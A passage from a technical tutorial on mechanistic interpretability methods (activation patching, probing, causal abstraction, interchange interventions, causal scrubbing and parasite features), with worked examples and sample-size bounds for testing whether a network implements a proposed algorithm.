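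Even unlimited data would not always identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and single circuits had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly under interventions. So although patching a given F has a definite effect, there may be no single true explanation for F to belong to.

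### What the probe learns

Patching also doesn't show that F is labeled correctly. Researchers often find features by training probes, and a probe may be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task and relies little on the model's activations. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) treats this as a causal mediation problem, with the language model as the mediator.

In one study, researchers trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text contained each program with its first and last grid, but none of the grids in between. They then trained a probe to predict those missing grids from the transformer's activations. The rules of the grid world can affect the probe's accuracy through the transformer's training, the probe's training, and the labels used to score the probe, but only the effect through the transformer's training is evidence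 about the transformer.

Let acc(R,S) be the accuracy when the model has learned from text generated under rules R, but the probe's training and test labels follow rules S. If R are the real rules and R′ are alternative ones, the model's contribution is

acc(R,R) − acc(R′,R)

Measuring this directly would require training a second language model. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and train a second probe on labels from R′, which gives acc(R,R′). They call R′ a valid baseline if

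acc(R′,R′) ≥ acc(R,R) and acc(R,R′) ≥ acc(R′,R)

Roughly, this means that the alternative labels are no harder to predict. By the second inequality, the model's contribution is at least acc(R,R) − acc(R,R′). So if the probe does better with the real rules than with the alternative ones, the model must have contributed something. By the first inequality, the same is true if we swap R and R′.

Jin and Rinard found evidence that the transformer had learned to represent the hidden grids. However, both inequalities involve a model trained under R′, so unless we train one, we have to justify them by argument. The method also requires knowing what the text would have been under different rules, which is rarely possible for human writing. A positive result shows only that the model encodes the hidden variable, not that the model uses the variable or that the variable makes any observations independent.

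### What we can estimate

The average effect of a specified intervention is much easier to estimate than conditional dependence. If the output is a probability, each effect lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 pairs of prompts are enough to estimate the average effect to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many features F contains, and the estimate requires no smoothness assumption.

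The claim that all of the effect goes through F also requires that nothing outside F matters. To test this, we draw two texts T and T′ independently, run the network on T′, and replace only F with its value on T. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing use swaps of this kind. If nothing outside F matters, the next-token distribution P(X|F(T),T′) will be the same as P(X|T). We have to compare the whole distributions for each pair of texts, because the direct effect could average zero while being +0.1 for half of the pairs and −0.1 for the others.

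The swap also gives an upper bound on what F loses:

I(X;T|F) ≤ E[ KL( P(X|T) ‖ P(X|F(T),T′) ) ]

The patched run receives information about T only through F, so averaging its output over T′ gives a prediction of X from F alone. The earlier bound from next-token probabilities applies to any such prediction, and averaging the predictions cannot raise the KL divergence. The bound therefore holds even if the patched activations never occur naturally. A small average KL divergence is good evidence that F is an approximate statistical mediator between X and an output from a separate run.

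The same result is weaker evidence for causal mediation, because the patched run may reach the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A large average is also ambiguous, because unnatural activations may disrupt the later layers even if F contains everything relevant. A small average doesn't rule out a pathway that bypasses F and matters for only a few pairs of texts.

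## Testing causal abstraction

Patching a feature shows how much the output changes, but not what the feature stands for or how the network combines it with other information. Causal abstraction is a stricter criterion. A researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm describes the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding part always have matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory.

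### An equality task

Suppose the input consists of four bits a, b, c and d, and the task is to decide whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal bits or both contain different bits. An obvious algorithm first computes two intermediate variables:

- E₁ = 1 if a = b, and 0 otherwise
- E₂ = 1 if c = d, and 0 otherwise
- answer = 1 if E₁ = E₂, and 0 otherwise

The following network solves the same task. It is adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

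- u₁ = ReLU(a − b), u₂ = ReLU(b − a), u₃ = ReLU(c − d), u₄ = ReLU(d − c)
- p = u₁ + u₂ and q = u₃ + u₄
- score = ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99 · (p + q) )

The sum p is 0 if a and b are equal and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for c and d. The score is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so we read a score of 0 as the answer 1.

An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of units and a function that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. We align E₁ with u₁ and u₂, and set E₁ = 1 if their activations are equal. We align E₂ with u₃ and u₄ in the same way. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention on whole groups, translating the network's new state gives the same result as making the translated intervention on the algorithm. The alignment specifies where the network represents each variable. *When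 Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under matching interventions even if we don't know this.

To test the alignment, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a prediction attached. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one group's activations from the source run into the base run, and do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm:

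| Run | a, b, c, d | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | E₁, E₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with E₁ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm agree in all three rows. The last row is a good test because neither input gives the answer 1 on its own, so a patch that merely carried over the source's answer would fail.

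With 16 possible inputs, we can check all 256 swaps for each variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did this for a version that uses three shapes instead of bits and has 81 inputs. They verified 81² swaps from a single source and 81³ swaps that take E₁ and E₂ from different sources. Even a complete check tests only activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that passing such a check amounts to having a constructive abstraction restricted to those activations.

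### Accuracy and alignment search

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for the alignment above. If we align E₁ with u₁ alone, it falls to 11/16, or 69%, when all inputs are equally likely. Swapping nothing would give 50%, so a partly correct alignment can look fairly good.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier researchers could not align the equality algorithm with groups of units in a trained network, but they succeeded after rotating the space of activations. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Let h be a layer's activations, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The feature is F = Rᵀh, and a swap replaces the base activations with

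h_new = h_base + R · (F_source − F_base)

Everything perpendicular to the k directions stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, to make the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and predicts the new output. The method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead keeps each variable's value and predicts that the network's behaviour won't change. It treats a hypothesis as a statement about which activations we can resample:

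1. Take a text and note the value of each variable in the hypothesis.
2. Replace every activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random text.
3. Replace the activations that supposedly carry a variable with their values on another random text where the variable has the same value.
4. Run the rest of the network, repeat for many texts, and compare its performance with the original.

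In the equality network, scrubbing under the correct hypothesis never changes the answer. Under the incorrect hypothesis that u₁ carries E₁ and u₂ is irrelevant, the scrubbed network keeps its original answer only 11/16 of the time. The interchange accuracy for this hypothesis is also 11/16, because both methods combine u₁ from a text with a known E₁ and u₂ from an unrelated text.

Step 3 resembles shuffling within groups in the permutation test, so we would have to bin a continuous variable. Performance is an average, so if we measure it by the network's loss, texts where scrubbing happens to help can offset texts where it hurts.

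### How many swaps are enough

For a fixed alignment, each random swap either matches the algorithm or doesn't, so the accuracy is a mean of zeros and ones. To estimate it to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(40) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 4,600

swaps. As with the average effect of an intervention, neither the number of features nor smoothness matters. If all 4,600 swaps match, the true failure rate is below about 0.065%, again with 95% confidence.

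But each swap has to use two new texts. If we reuse 1,000 texts in every possible pair, we get almost a million swaps, but the texts form only 500 separate pairs. The version of Hoeffding's inequality for averages over pairs then guarantees the accuracy only to within 6 percentage points.

A sample also can't show that there are no failures, and the remaining 0.065% may all involve one kind of text. If a new distribution makes that kind of text ten times as likely, it can make pairs of such texts a hundred times as likely, and the failure rate could rise from 0.065% to 6.5%. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) therefore defines the error of an abstraction relative to a stated set of interventions and environments.

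As with the bound from next-token probabilities, comparing many candidates on the same data takes a larger sample. Picking the best of 1,000 alignments with the same guarantee takes about 13,200 swaps. Distributed alignment search chooses among infinitely many rotations, so its accuracy on the training swaps has no such guarantee. Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, because researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes.

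### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A more serious objection concerns the kind of map that the alignment may use. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of abstraction permits any invertible map φ. We apply φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to get activations for the later layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task passes all interchange interventions on every network that satisfies five assumptions:

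- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions. The paper proves, for instance, that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second one with probability one.

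The theorem is plausible because φ can act as an enormous lookup table. Since every text has its own activations, φ can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and use the others to identify the text. A swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no text produces naturally, so we can make the inverse of φ map this combination to activations that lead to the output we want. The construction depends on exact activations determining the text, which also makes any two passages trivially independent given those activations.

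A small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates the problem. Of its two units, D₁ equals E₁ and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four bits in one step. The output copies D₂. Since E₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂, we can translate the two units into E₁ and E₂, swap E₁, and translate back. This changes D₂ to the answer for the new E₁, so the accuracy is 100%. But the circuit never compares c with d separately and never uses D₁, so the step that combines E₁ with E₂ takes place in our map.

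Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. In a three-layer network trained on the equality task, rotations aligned the algorithm with the last layer much less well than with earlier ones, but a flexible nonlinear map had nearly perfect accuracy at every layer. Its accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights. They then repeated the test on the name-completion task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training.

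These accuracies come from swaps held out of training, so the maps had not just memorised individual swaps. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A test on held-out texts of the same kind can therefore miss a failure that a test on new kinds of text would reveal.

### Restricting the map and testing generalisation

One response is to allow only simple maps, but this may miss real structure, since some networks appear to encode information nonlinearly. The Pythia experiments seem to favour linear maps, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify the intuition that maps should be simple. If we allow nonlinear maps, we need some other way to decide how complex a map can be. One useful check is to fit the same class of maps to a randomly initialised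 network. If accuracy is high there too, high accuracy on the trained network is weak evidence.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep a broad definition of what it means to implement an algorithm. They argue that even a strange map gives real control over the network's output, but that it may lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the equality task for faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to solve it for arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this if the child used a lookup table for faces. They also cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on new variants of a task.

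We could fit the alignment on some names, subjects or sentence patterns and test it on others. For any new distribution we can sample from, 4,600 swaps are again enough to estimate accuracy, but it is difficult to decide which new distributions matter.

Simple maps can also produce misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that gives a sentence about a man a singular verb and a sentence about a woman a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for men and +1 for women, and the later layers ignore it when choosing the verb. The second, s, controls the verb, which is singular if s is negative and plural if s is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject, so s is always −1.

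We can also describe the layer by g and s − g, which is an invertible linear change of coordinates. A sentence about a man then has the values −1 and 0. If we replace the first value with +1, taken from a sentence about a woman, and change back to the original coordinates, s becomes +1 and the verb becomes plural. The test seems to confirm a feature that makes the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, although the network has no such feature. A rotation can also produce this false result if the two genders are far enough apart. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two axes moves s by half the difference in g. In this example that brings s exactly to zero, so a larger difference would make it positive.

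The paper proves that such "parasite features" exist under fairly general conditions, with stricter conditions for rotations, and finds them in real models. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates was enough to make gender control the verb's number.

A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, so we might expect it to have a feature for carrying a one. If we replace that feature's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a feature, but the slightly more flexible map did. However, one direction in the plane it found separated sums with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, which is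 strong evidence that the model hardly needs it for addition, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. Checking whether the patched activations fall outside the natural distribution may not help, because they can resemble those the model produces for other texts.

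### Stating the claim before the test

Researchers should specify the algorithm, the class of maps and the texts in advance, because the results depend heavily on them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend specifying the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions that could measure it, and the equivalence class (all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well).

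For the name-completion task, the estimand could be one algorithm's accuracy on swaps between sentences, using a rotation fitted at one layer on a list of other names. The equivalence class then contains every algorithm that predicts the same outputs for those swaps. In the equality network, for example, swaps of E₁ can't distinguish our algorithm from one that computes E₁ and then gets the answer directly from E₁, c and d. Successful swaps of E₂ would support including E₂ as a variable, but other algorithms might still fit. Two different algorithms perfectly matched Méloux and colleagues' small network under interventions, so even testing everything may leave more than one candidate. High accuracy is therefore evidence that an algorithm describes the network, but not that it's the only one that does.

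Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. A typical example is calling something "the circuit" after showing only that patching it changes the output. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", so the proportion depends on how readers understand those words.

### What abstraction implies about independence

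The theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues is deterministic, and we use a distribution over texts only to measure accuracy. Whether an abstraction makes two outputs X and Y independent given F depends on the algorithm.

Let the four bits in the equality task be independent coin flips, and let F consist of u₁ and u₂, which carry E₁. Let X be the network's answer and Y a second output that gives E₂. X and Y are independent before we condition on anything. But the answer depends on both E₁ and E₂, and F carries only E₁, so once F is known, X determines Y and I(X;Y|F) is one bit. Two binary outputs can therefore be as dependent as possible given a feature, even when the abstraction is perfect and the feature is perfectly aligned.

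We can say more if the algorithm's output depends on the text only through the variable aligned with F. Assume that X is a yes-or-no answer and that the model always gives the more probable one. As in the earlier swap test, copy F from one text into a run on an unrelated text, and let δ be the probability that the patched answer differs from the first text's own answer. The patched run then predicts X from F alone with an error rate of δ. If δ is at most one half, Fano's inequality then gives

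I(X;Y|F) ≤ H(X|F) ≤ −δ · log₂ δ − (1−δ) · log₂(1−δ)

for any Y. If 3,500 fresh swaps produce no disagreement, δ is below 0.086% with 95% confidence, and I(X;Y|F) is below 0.01 bits. This holds even if the map is nonlinear or the feature is a parasite, because the argument needs only F's ability to predict the answer. But for the same reason, the bound may tell us little about why X and Y are related. A copy of the answer would pass the test too.

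The bound doesn't apply if the model samples its answers from its output probabilities. Suppose a model answers two questions about each text in separate runs. Among texts with F = 1, the probability of "yes" is 99% for both questions in half of the texts and 51% for both in the other half. The more probable answer is always "yes", so a test that compares only the more probable answers finds no failures. Yet among these texts, the sampled answers have a correlation of 0.31 and share 0.063 bits. To detect this, we have to compare the full output distributions, as in the earlier bound based on KL divergence.

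Like the bound from next-token probabilities, an abstraction implies nothing about whether two passages of a human-written text are independent, because both passages are part of the network's input.
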